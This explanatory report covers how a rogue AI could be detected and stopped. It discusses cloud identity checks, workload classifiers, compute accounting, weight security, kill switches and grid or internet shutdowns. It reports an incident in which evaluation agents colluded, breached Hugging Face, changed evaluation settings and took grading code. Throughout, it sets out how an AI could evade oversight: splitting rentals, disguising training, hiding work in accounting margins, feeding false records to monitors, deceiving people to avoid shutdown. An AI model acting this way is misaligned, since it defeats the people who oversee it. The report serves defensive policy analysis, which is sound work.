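Egan and Heim suggested setting the first threshold at the compute used to train a model like GPT-4, which they say cost an estimated $50 million. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 FLOP. A customer with 1,000 H100s running at maximum speed would reach that in four months, but one with a single eight-chip server would take 40 years.

That threshold suits their purpose of finding companies that develop the most capable models. They left inference out of the scheme. They also expected nearly all customers to use either far less than the threshold or far more, because a big training run needs thousands of linked chips and usually a negotiation with the provider's sales staff. A rogue AI that is only running copies of itself doesn't need linked servers, so it could rent them one at a time from many providers and look like a small customer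 to each.

Suppose the AI tries to rent 1,000 H100s, and each provider checks the identity only of customers who rent more than a certain number of chips. The table uses the October 2026 rental price of about $2,000 a month per chip.

| Chips a customer can rent without a check | Monthly rent for that many | Providers needed for 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 760 | $1.5 million | 2 |
| 64 | $128,000 | 16 |
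| 8 | $16,000 | 125 |

A threshold of eight chips looks reasonable for long rentals, since anyone who spends $16,000 a month on servers is probably a business that can easily provide identity documents. It would not affect a student who rents one chip. To spare people who need more than eight chips for an afternoon, regulators could count chip-hours and require checks only after a set amount, such as the equivalent of eight chips for a week, which costs about $3,700. But the AI could then avoid the checks by switching to new accounts before reaching the limit. With 125 servers, it would need 125 new accounts every week.

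Splitting up also slows the AI down. By the earlier arithmetic, 64 chips wired together produce about six times as many tokens as the same chips in eight separate servers. A low threshold could therefore help a lot even if the AI evaded every check, because it would have to give up its large clusters to do so.

Egan and Heim want the threshold reviewed regularly as methods improve. These reviews matter even more for single servers. If methods become three times as efficient each year, work that takes eight chips today will fit on one in two years. Checks would then have to cover almost every customer to have the same effect.

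### Pooling customer data

If providers don't compare records, the AI can use the same false identity with all of them. Pooling records would let providers apply the threshold to a customer's total across all providers. With a 64-chip threshold, the AI would then need 16 identities with no visible connection, such as a shared director or bank account. This would make it harder for the AI to split its computing among identities, but providers still couldn't link identities that really were separate.

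American antitrust law may restrict this kind of cooperation between competitors. Egan and Heim think a careful design could avoid the problem, since US authorities have said that companies may share information about cyberattacks. They also suggest private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the others. That would be safer than one central database of names and identity numbers, which a rogue AI that needed false identities would have good reason to steal.

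### What banks have achieved

Banks' experience with customers splitting transactions isn't encouraging. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and some customers responded by dividing their money into smaller deposits. Congress eventually made this practice, called structuring, a crime.

Enforcement was also slow to start. Egan and Heim write that regulators let banks ignore the reporting duty from 1972 to 1985. Reports rose sharply only after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000.

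Banks and the police stop very little illicit money. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze around 0.2 percent of the criminal money that passes through the financial system. It put the amount available for laundering at $1.6 trillion in 2009, so 0.2 percent would be about $3 billion a year. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $274 billion worldwide on fighting financial crime in 2022, including $40.7 billion in the United States. That is far more than the amount seized or frozen, though the two figures come from different years and the spending covers much more than identity checks.

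Seizures are a poor measure of what the checks prevent, because they leave out criminals who never managed to open an account. Cloud companies also have an advantage over banks. Laundered money can be gone within hours, so a bank that discovers it late has usually lost it. A cloud provider can still switch off a rogue AI's servers months later, because the AI needs them for as long as it runs. However, cloud companies would start without the specialized police and fifty years of practice that banks have.

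### Privacy and small providers

Providers would have to collect home addresses, dates of birth and government identity numbers from people who have done nothing wrong. A government could misuse a list of everyone who rents AI chips, for example to monitor critics or foreign researchers. Egan and Heim reply that a provider needs only identity documents and billing records, and never has to look at a customer's code or data. This addresses the concern about trade secrets, but a government could still misuse the list of customers.

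Encryption limits what identity checks can achieve. Some cloud services encrypt customers' work so that even the provider can't read it, and the provider then largely has to trust what the customer says the work is for. Technical monitoring could provide some of the missing information, but it would further reduce privacy.

Small providers object to the cost of the checks. Egan and Heim expected the burden to be low because their threshold would affect only a few customers of companies like Microsoft, Google and Amazon. A threshold of eight chips would also cover many small firms that rent out a few hundred chips and have no compliance staff. These firms would pay much more per customer than Microsoft would, and some might close or sell to a bigger rival. A shared verification service would help, since each customer could pass one check and use the result with every provider. Exempting small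 providers would be a mistake, because a rogue AI looking for single servers would go to them first.

### What leaky checks can still do

Even checks that miss most false identities would make each new account harder for a rogue AI to open. The AI would have to steal documents, form companies or recruit people, and each of these takes time and could fail. The checks would also slow its recovery after a shutdown. If a new account takes two days to approve instead of ten minutes, an AI that loses its servers can't move everything the same night unless it already has spare accounts.

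The risk of discovery also grows with the number of accounts an AI uses. Suppose each account independently has a 5 percent chance a month of attracting a serious investigation. (The figure is invented, and real accounts wouldn't be fully independent.) An AI with one account would have a 74 percent chance of avoiding investigation for six months. With 16 accounts, that chance would be below 1 percent.

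How much the AI loses at that point depends on whether providers pool their records. Each account that passed a check has on record a name, a payment method and the internet addresses its user connected from. If providers pool this information, investigators may find several of the other accounts within hours. If they don't, the AI could keep running on 15 of its 16 accounts while investigators send legal requests to one company after another.

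## Detecting unauthorized AI workloads

Identity checks are no help against an AI that runs on its own hidden servers, and little help against one that has hijacked an honest customer's account. Investigators have to look for the building that houses the hidden servers, or, if the AI is in a known data center, work out what the chips there are doing.

### Signs of a hidden data center

Electricity use is probably the hardest sign of an unauthorized AI workload to hide. According to Parshall's *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026), a server with eight H100 chips is rated at 10.2 kilowatts (kW). Servers usually draw about 80 percent of their rating, and Parshall adds 60 percent for cooling. One server therefore draws about 13 kW at the electricity meter, as much as 11 American homes, and 1,000 chips draw 1.6 megawatts (MW). At the top end, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*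 estimates that a Google site in Nebraska with the equivalent of about 199,000 H100s uses 237 MW before cooling.

Chips turn nearly all of this electricity into heat, so analysts look for cooling equipment in satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) analyzes how that equipment changes with the size of the site. A site with 10,000 H100e usually has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers but needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor, which is a rare combination. Among American commercial buildings, 43 percent of those above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. At 1,000 H100e, the chillers look like those on a hospital or supermarket.

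| Size (H100e) | Electricity with cooling | What is visible from outside | Best way to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13 kW | Almost nothing | Electricity meter records |
| 16 | 26 kW | Perhaps an extra air conditioner | Electricity meter records |
| 100 | 160 kW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | Electricity records, tips from people |
| 1,000 | 1.6 MW | Chillers like a hospital's | Electricity records, tips from people |
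| 10,000 | 16 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | Satellite images |
| 200,000 | Over 237 MW | A huge campus, years of construction | News, permits and satellite images |

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centers only above about 10 MW. Their evidence is a single test, in which Joshua Clymer's image classifier found every data center above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents could escape notice if its owner tried to hide it.

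Data centers are often easier to spot while they are being built than after they are finished. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that satellites would probably catch an underwater data center during construction or repair if analysts watched shipyards and cable-laying ships. Finding one that was already running would be much harder.

In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 large American sites with a total of about 2.5 million H100 equivalents. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warned that it could easily miss sites below 100 MW. TechSpot reports that its estimates of a site's power can also be wrong by a factor of two, depending on how fast the cooling fans run. Satellite images are therefore better for finding large sites than for measuring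 how much compute they hold.

### Finding small sites from power records

Parshall estimates that electricity companies could often detect much smaller sites, including clusters that use as little as 25 kW, about what a cluster at the 16-chip limit in MIRI's proposed treaty would use. About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average at least that much, but most use far more by day than by night. A typical building's average load is about half its peak, while an AI cluster runs at nearly full power around the clock. In one sample of buildings averaging over 50 kW, only 0.8 percent had a similarly flat load. If that share held for all 943,000 buildings, inspectors would have about 7,500 to visit.

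Utilities already look for suspicious electricity use. Sacramento's utility flagged customers who averaged more than 3.8 kW, well below the use of a single eight-chip server, and gave the lists to the police. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, at perhaps 4,000 sites using 20 to 40 kW each. The utility BC Hydro compared the power entering each part of its network with the power recorded by customers' meters, and cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

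A cluster is much harder to find if it shares a meter with a factory or hospital. Parshall estimates that 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to hide a 16-chip cluster. To secretly train a model with 10^26 FLOP in two years, a company would need about 130 such clusters. Fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The US workplace safety agency carries out about ten times that many.

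The odds of catching a rogue AI are much worse. It can operate from a single cluster, and inspectors would need about 112,000 visits a year to find that cluster with the same confidence. If it had 130 clusters, the 3,000 yearly inspections would find only about three within two years. Investigators would then have to trace the rest through payments, suppliers or network connections.

Network traffic would reveal little during normal operation. The eight-chip server described earlier writes about 1,400 tokens a second, which is only a few kilobytes of text. Copying the 525 GB weights file onto the server is more noticeable, since it would fill a one-gigabit connection for over an hour, but the AI has to do that only once.

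Parshall's method also assumes honest meter data and does not account for sites that generate their own electricity. It requires the local utility to cooperate, which a country sheltering the AI would not allow. A botnet of gaming PCs would be practically invisible in these records.

The method will also become less effective as chips improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a 1.6-fold yearly gain in chip performance per watt. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a task threefold a year, the power needed would fall almost fivefold a year. A task that takes 10 MW today, enough for satellites to find the site, would take about 0.4 MW in two years.

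### What operators can measure without reading customers' data

None of this would expose a rogue AI in a data center that everyone knows about. The operator of that data center has better information. Ansari notes that cloud companies already record chip-hours, power use and network traffic for billing and fraud detection. Nvidia's chips also produce readings about their own activity. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine of them once a second:

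- how busy the processor is, and how busy the memory is;
- how much memory is in use;
- power draw and temperature;
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory;
- how much data enters and leaves the chip.

These readings contain none of the customer's code, data or model weights, and collecting them doesn't measurably slow the chip. But they come from software on the server, so a rogue AI that controlled the server could fake them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores measuring a chip's timing and memory behavior instead, for cases where nobody can trust its built-in counters.

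Another option is to measure the electric current from outside. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of an H200, a newer version of the H100. Hacking the server wouldn't change what the probe measures, but someone has to install and protect a probe on every chip.

### How the patterns differ

Training repeats a cycle many thousands of times. The model processes a batch of text, the chips calculate how each weight should change, and then they exchange results and update the weights. In a large cluster, one cycle takes about a second. Power use is high during the calculation and drops while the chips communicate. Power swings in AI data centers are large enough to wear out batteries, generators and cooling systems early, according to The Star's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its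 own data centres* (2026).

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 930 five-second power traces of chips running 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power during the weight update, when the chip is mostly moving data; inference has no such update. Training also uses roughly three times as much energy per token as inference, because after processing the text it must calculate the changes to the weights, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the processing.

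Inference has two stages. The chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast a model reads a prompt, and power is high during this stage. Memory bandwidth limits how fast the model writes the answer. Customers' requests start and finish at different times, so a busy service has no regular pattern. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) found that the supply current differs greatly between the two stages. A monitor given only recordings of a model writing text flagged every recording of the same model reading prompts.

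### How well classifiers work

Classifiers have been able to recognize AI workloads for several years. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) cites a classifier from 2022 that was 95 percent accurate across ten model designs. Newer studies also test how classifiers perform when someone tries to fool them.

Rahman, who works at MIRI, and Tajdari ran 162 types of workload on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop card to the B200. Their classifier also recognized undisguised training on chip models it had no data from, with at least 99 percent accuracy. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the once-a-second rhythm in a whole data center's power draw. Their method needs only one meter taking two readings a second, but they tested it on simulated data.

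| Study | Signals | Question | Main result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine readings on nine chip models | Training or not? | 98.2% accurate | 43–87% accurate |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into one H200 | Training, inference or non-AI work? | 97% accurate | Detected 48–88% of the time, or at least 98% with an extra check for weight updates |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated meter for a whole data center | Training or inference? | Detected at least 96% of training runs | Detected in 27% of five-minute periods, but at least 87% of runs over a day |

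People can disguise training by changing its rhythm or mixing it with other work, and accuracy falls most when the classifier's training data didn't include that disguise. But the disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent. Kimpson and colleagues found that hiding training from the data-center meter took 93 to 267 percent more compute to get an equally good model, though they measured this on a very small model. At these rates, a rogue AI disguising its training on 1,000 chips would progress only as fast as it would on roughly 270 to 720 chips without the disguise.

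Detecting hidden training would help enforce a treaty like MIRI's, but a rogue AI can do most of what it needs to with inference alone. Developers also constantly run legitimate training in their own data centers, so detecting training there would not show that it was unauthorized.

Kimpson's method may be more useful because it looks for any undeclared work, not just training. The operator declares what a chip will do, an inspector records the electrical current during that work, and a monitor flags anything different. Kimpson tested this on one H200 with 23.4 hours of recordings. The monitor caught all 188 periods of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

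A monitor like this might notice a rogue AI on a hijacked machine that normally renders video or runs weather models. But Kimpson used one tiny model with 168 million parameters and tested only for hidden training, so it is unknown whether the monitor could distinguish one large model's inference from another's. A cloud company would also have to record every kind of work its customers might run. If an intruder is already active during the recording, the monitor may classify the intruder's work as normal. Kimpson recommends periodically running known unauthorized work to check that the alarm goes off.

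### Why false alarms matter so much

Rogue jobs would be extremely rare, so even an accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a cloud company runs a million jobs, 100 of which belong to a rogue AI. Its detector catches 95 percent of the rogue jobs and wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest ones. The company gets 95 real alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 percent of the alerts are real. In general:

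*share of alerts that are real = rogue jobs × detection rate ÷ (rogue jobs × detection rate + honest jobs × false alarm rate)*

Rahman and Tajdari's false alarm rate was 3.06 percent, which would give about 30,600 false alerts per million jobs. If 10,000 alerts each took an hour to investigate, five people could clear them in a year. If those alerts came from a single day's jobs, the company would need 1,250 investigators.

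Continuous monitoring has the same problem. One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 11,000 false alarms an hour across 100,000 chips, and Kimpson's recordings are too short to rule out a higher rate.

A second test would help a lot if it made different mistakes. In the example, adding a detector with the same error rates would leave 90 real alerts and 100 false ones. Two tests based on power draw would probably share many of their mistakes, so the second test should use network traffic or account records instead. Waiting longer also helps. Kimpson and colleagues reduced the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent per run by combining a whole day of readings, but the AI could copy itself elsewhere in that time.

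### When unauthorized work looks like authorized work

The hardest case to detect is a rogue deployment of a developer's own model on the developer's own chips. It uses the same weights and software as the copies that serve customers, and its power draw, memory use and network traffic look the same because the chips are doing the same kind of work. Better classifiers of these signals therefore won't show that the deployment is unauthorized.

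Compute accounting treats the problem more like bookkeeping:

1. The developer records who authorized each job and how many tokens it used.
2. It works out how much chip time those tokens should have taken.
3. It measures how long the chips were actually busy.
4. It investigates any work that the records don't explain.

An eight-chip server that generates 1,400 tokens a second can produce 121 million a day. If its records cover only 100 million and its electrical current shows that the chips were busy all day, 21 million tokens are unaccounted for. Based on Epoch AI's range for how many tokens equal one person's working day, those could represent a day's work by 3 to 90 people.

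An outside inspector who doesn't trust the operator's records could use electricity instead. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, work out how much hidden computation a power meter would miss. The same operation can take more or less energy depending on the data, the number format and the chip's settings, and this uncertainty leaves room to hide work:

*most hidden work = (uncertainty in the declared work's energy + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ least energy per hidden operation*

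For instance, the declared work might take between 800 and 1,000 kilowatt-hours, and overhead such as cooling between 200 and 250. The inspector has to accept any total up to 1,250, so an operator who kept both at the low end would have 250 kilowatt-hours left for hidden work. Hidden work is also limited by how much time the declared work leaves free on the chips.

Kimpson and colleagues used measurements from Nvidia A100 chips to calculate that hidden work could reach at most 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. The limit exceeds 100 percent because hidden work might use numbers with fewer bits, which the chip processes faster. Reaching this limit may not be possible, but one schedule hid at least 41 percent. The limit fell to 5.9 percent if inspectors could re-run the declared work under the same chip settings.

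Even 5.9 percent is a lot at a large company. For Anthropic at the end of 2025, it would have been about 70,000 H100 equivalents. The foothold that METR's David Rein gained there needed perhaps 40 chips, which would be too few to show up in energy totals.

A developer can search its own systems for a rogue AI much better than an outside inspector can, because it can check each server and each request. Forty chips with no authorized job would be obvious in server-level records. The AI could instead send its requests to copies that already serve customers, a few to each, so that the unaccounted-for tokens on each server stayed within the normal margin of error. The developer could prevent this by having its servers refuse any request without a verified sender.

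That still leaves unauthorized work inside an authorized job. An agent asked to fix a bug might spend a fifth of its tokens on its own project, and the accounts would still balance. The developer could look for jobs that use unusually many tokens, but legitimate jobs vary too much for this to work well. Even among tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5's token use typically varied tenfold. To catch the agent, a person or another AI would have to read its work, which for customers' jobs means giving up the privacy that power and memory readings preserve.

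A rogue AI could also make its own jobs look authorized if it could edit the accounts. AI agents now write much of the leading companies' software, possibly including the programs that schedule jobs and count tokens. Developers should therefore keep the accounts on separate machines that their agents can't change, and compare them with readings from electrical current probes that don't depend on the servers' software.

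## Securing data centers and shutting machines down in an emergency

A developer that finds 40 chips doing unauthorized work can switch them off, but that solves the problem only if the AI's weights haven't left the data center. Security therefore has to keep the weights inside and let people shut the machines down quickly.

### Keeping the weights inside

In 2024 the research organization RAND defined five security levels for model weights. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a developer's defenses could probably stop.

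| Level | Strongest attacker the defenses should stop | Attacker's rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | A few days, $1,000 |
| 2 | One skilled professional | A few weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal gang or an insider | Ten people for months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading spy agency on a routine operation | 100 people for a year, $10 million |
| 5 | A leading spy agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people for years, $1 billion |

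RAND had human thieves in mind, but a rogue AI would start as an insider, because it already runs on machines that hold its weights, and its developer may have given it passwords for ordinary work. It could also match the 1,000-person team in the last row in number of workers with about 70 H100e, at Epoch AI's central ratio, though a spy agency also has people who can physically enter a building.

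No leading company seems to have publicly claimed level 4 or 5 on RAND's scale in 2026. Anthropic said in May 2025 that its stronger safeguards were meant to stop criminal groups and most other thieves, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. That is close to level 3, except that it doesn't cover the hardest insider cases. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes many new safeguards but doesn't place them on the scale.

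Limits on outgoing data use the size of the weights against a thief:

*time to copy the weights out = size of the file ÷ maximum outgoing rate*

Copying a terabyte (8 trillion bits) out of a data center would take 2.2 hours at one gigabit a second, nine days at 10 megabits a second, and three months at one megabit a second. If Anthropic could catch a rogue model within days or weeks, as METR's David Rein expected, a bandwidth cap that makes copying take months would leave a comfortable margin.

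Limiting outgoing data is difficult because AI companies have to send data out all day. At roughly four bytes per token, OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day come to about 76 terabytes of text, so a cap on the whole company would be useless. A cap on each server would work much better. The eight-chip server described earlier writes 1,400 tokens a second, or only 45 kilobits a second. If it were limited to 100 kilobits a second, sending a terabyte would take two and a half years. An AI that controlled 100 such servers could send a different piece from each and finish in nine days, so the company would also need to monitor the total.

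Compression weakens the cap, since halving the size of the file halves the time needed to send it out. A cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a hard drive. Developers deal with that through separation of duties, which means no single person or account can do something dangerous alone. One engineer asks for a copy of the weights, another has to approve it, and a separate team keeps the records. Anthropic said in 2025 that it required two people to authorize access to its weights.

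Requiring one engineer to approve another's request is a good defense against a bribed employee or a stolen password. It becomes weaker as AI agents take over more of the work, because both engineers may rely on copies of the same model. At least one approver should be a person who can understand the request without the model's explanation.

None of this helps with models whose weights are already public, such as Mistral Large 4.

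### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had been communicating with each other, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation. According to OpenAI, five agents also ran commands on its own research computers on July 19, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

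OpenAI responded by halting research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then checked the other jobs one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On August 18, its largest planned run was still on hold.

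OpenAI also tightened its monitoring. Detectors now inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which read the agent's actions and written reasoning. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the job if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

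Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports OpenAI's estimate that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is encouraging, but it was made with hindsight about a known incident. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real goals. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki replied that the company designs its training to minimize the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

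Monitors can miss many attacks. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. According to Axios, half of the attacks went undetected in all ten trials, and the monitoring caught only eight every time. The test was for a model from early 2026, so both the monitors and the models have probably improved since.

Despite OpenAI's new isolation rules, another failure gave a research model limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Frontier training now runs with no live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

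### A 35-second off switch

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to do so. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the steps:

1. The monitoring system flags a job and sends its identification number to Control Room. If the risk is high enough, it can pause the job without waiting for staff.
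2. The next time the job asks the model to generate something, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses.

The delay occurs because the software caches recent permissions instead of asking Control Room every time. OpenAI is trying to make the halt immediate. If Control Room breaks down, or somebody turns it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all the requests it controls until the service returns. An AI would therefore gain nothing for itself by disabling the system, although it could stop OpenAI's research, including any work on defense.

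Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, while the services that customers use have separate shutdown arrangements. Control Room's main weakness is that it can refuse a job only if the job sends it a permission request. A rogue AI that ran its weights with its own software, on a server it had taken over, would never send one, so staff would have to find the server and turn it off to stop that copy.

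Other companies sell switches that stop customers' agents. Salesforce's MuleSoft offers one that can halt a single request, an agent or a company's whole account, and then block the passwords and other credentials the agent needs. This is useful for agents that a company has set up itself, but an agent that had secretly created other accounts could keep using them.

### From monitoring to cutting the power

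In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) set out six escalating responses, the last of which is cutting a data center off from the electricity grid. The paper, written at Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, covers only the United States.

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the AI | Developer, or the company using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
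| 2. Disconnect it and cancel its credentials | Developer, cloud company | It has accounts nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the data center | The data center's operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or is compromised |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, the building's operator | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
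| 6. Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the AI has chips abroad |

Developers and cloud companies can carry out the early steps in minutes if they know what to stop, and those steps do the least damage. Cutting the power is the least precise option because everyone else using the building may lose service too.

Colgan and colleagues use an invented case to show how the early steps could fail. A medium-sized firm licenses a frontier model, fine-tunes it for commercial hacking work and runs it as an agent in a rented part of a data center. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities. The model's developer can't shut it down, because the license gives the developer no control over the firm's version or its hardware. The agent has created so many credentials that nobody has a full list to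 cancel. It also feeds the firm false records, so the firm's monitoring looks normal.

The early steps can also fail because the developer is unwilling to act, perhaps for commercial reasons, or because people can't agree in time that the AI is out of control. Several such failures may be more likely to happen together than chance would suggest because, as Colgan and colleagues point out, a hostile AI would try to cause them by deceiving or threatening the people who could order a shutdown.

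### Why cutting the power is harder than it sounds

Data centers have batteries and generators that keep them running when the grid fails, and these work just as well when a government disconnects the building on purpose. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. Operators often store enough fuel for a day or more, and trucks can bring more. To stop the AI sooner, somebody would have to go in and turn off the generators. That requires the operator's cooperation or a way to force entry, the same obstacle that stopped step 4.

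The law is a bigger problem. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that electricity rules don't provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site because its computers are harming people thousands of miles away. If the companies refuse to act, officials would realistically need a court order, and the AI might copy itself elsewhere before anyone carried it out.

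If a disaster threatened the whole country, officials might ignore legal obstacles. The lack of authority matters most in less extreme cases, such as the hypothetical hacking agent, where the danger is serious but a utility's lawyers would still want an order.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Representative Ted Lieu and others, would require AI companies to build in a way to shut down a rogue model. According to DW, the company would do this by disabling or slowing down technical processes, not by throwing a physical switch. A related proposal would require companies to report incidents to a federal department within seven days, and the department would have 48 hours to tell Congress about the worst ones (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages*). Seven days is far too slow for an emergency response, but the reports would help officials learn from incidents.

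The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues against the bill. An attacker taking control of a shutdown system is a real danger, as it is with chips that can be disabled remotely. OpenAI's design, in which tampering stops the models, protects against an AI that resists shutdown. But tampering would also cut off a hospital that depends on those models, so any switch that affects public services would need a backup that works without the models.

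Colgan and colleagues think current proposals focus too much on who should decide to stop an AI and too little on how anyone would do it. A law naming the official in charge would not by itself shut down the generators. The most useful preparations would probably be a list of which operators to call, agreements on who pays if the alarm is false, and regular drills in which staff actually shut down part of a data center.

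### Shutting down the internet, and more extreme options

Once copies of a rogue AI are running around the world, disconnecting a single data center would not stop it. In the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three extreme measures that the United States might try quickly and without other countries' help. Vermeer assumed that the AI threatens human survival or the government's existence, because none of the three measures would make sense against a lesser threat.

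The most destructive way to shut machines down in an emergency is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. The explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics by producing high voltages in wires and circuits. At its strongest, the pulse could put 500 volts across a conductor one centimeter long. But buildings block much of the pulse, and a metal-sided building with no windows would weaken the field tenfold. Nobody knows how many computers inside data centers would fail.

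One nuclear explosion would produce a strong electromagnetic pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, roughly the size of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. The explosions would probably wreck power grids and communications that people need to fight back, while an AI with shielded machines or stored backups might survive. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. If the targets were a few known data centers, cutting their power would do far less harm.

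Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies to spread and coordinate. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- **Withdrawing routes.** Large networks constantly tell each other which addresses they can reach. If all the biggest ones withdrew this information at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of these networks are probably based outside the United States, and automatic systems might undo the change.
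- **Disabling the address book.** The domain name system turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them are based in the United States, so this is the more practical option. Saved copies would keep most lookups working for about a day, however, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
- **Disconnecting cables and exchanges.** There are more than 1,000 internet exchanges and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Private links and satellites would still carry some of it.

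An internet shutdown that worked would also cut off banks, emergency services and the control systems of power and water companies. It would contain the AI without stopping it, because copies already running would still have chips and electricity. People would have to find those copies without using the internet. Still, slower connections could greatly hinder an AI spread over many small sites, because it could not easily send a 525 GB weights file to a new server over a satellite link or split one large model between cities.

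The third option is to use other AI systems against the rogue one. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto the same computers as the rogue AI and use up their processing power. Another would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. Both would need to be excellent at hacking, and an AI free enough to beat the rogue system might itself escape control. Digital vermin would also slow down any honest user's computer they reached.

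Vermeer thinks these AI tools, though highly speculative, are more likely to work than the other two options. Defenders could run them on whole data centers, while the rogue AI has to collect whatever machines it can steal or rent. Denying it computing power helps most directly here, because a tool running on a thousand times as many chips as the rogue AI can search for flaws in many more systems at once. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defense against other models.

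Vermeer concludes that none of these measures is reliable, and that governments should focus on prevention and on planning with other countries before a crisis. The study didn't cover an ordinary, coordinated shutdown of known data centers, so the conclusion about reliability doesn't apply to that.

### Why officials might not agree on what to do

An off switch helps only if the people in charge can decide whether to use it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, an exercise RAND held over two months beginning in spring 2025. Fifty people took part, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest researchers. Each group played the president's top national security advisers for two hours.

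In the first half, a cyberattack took over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the power and water systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. The players had to recommend a response. The second half was set a week later, when the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, spread around the world and begun taking over factories. The agents gave no hint of what they wanted.

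The right response depended on who had attacked. If China was responsible, the players saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted China in an international coalition. If a rogue AI was responsible, the players needed China's immediate help to lock down networks. These responses were incompatible, since a government can't easily mobilize against a country while asking it to shut off its data centers.

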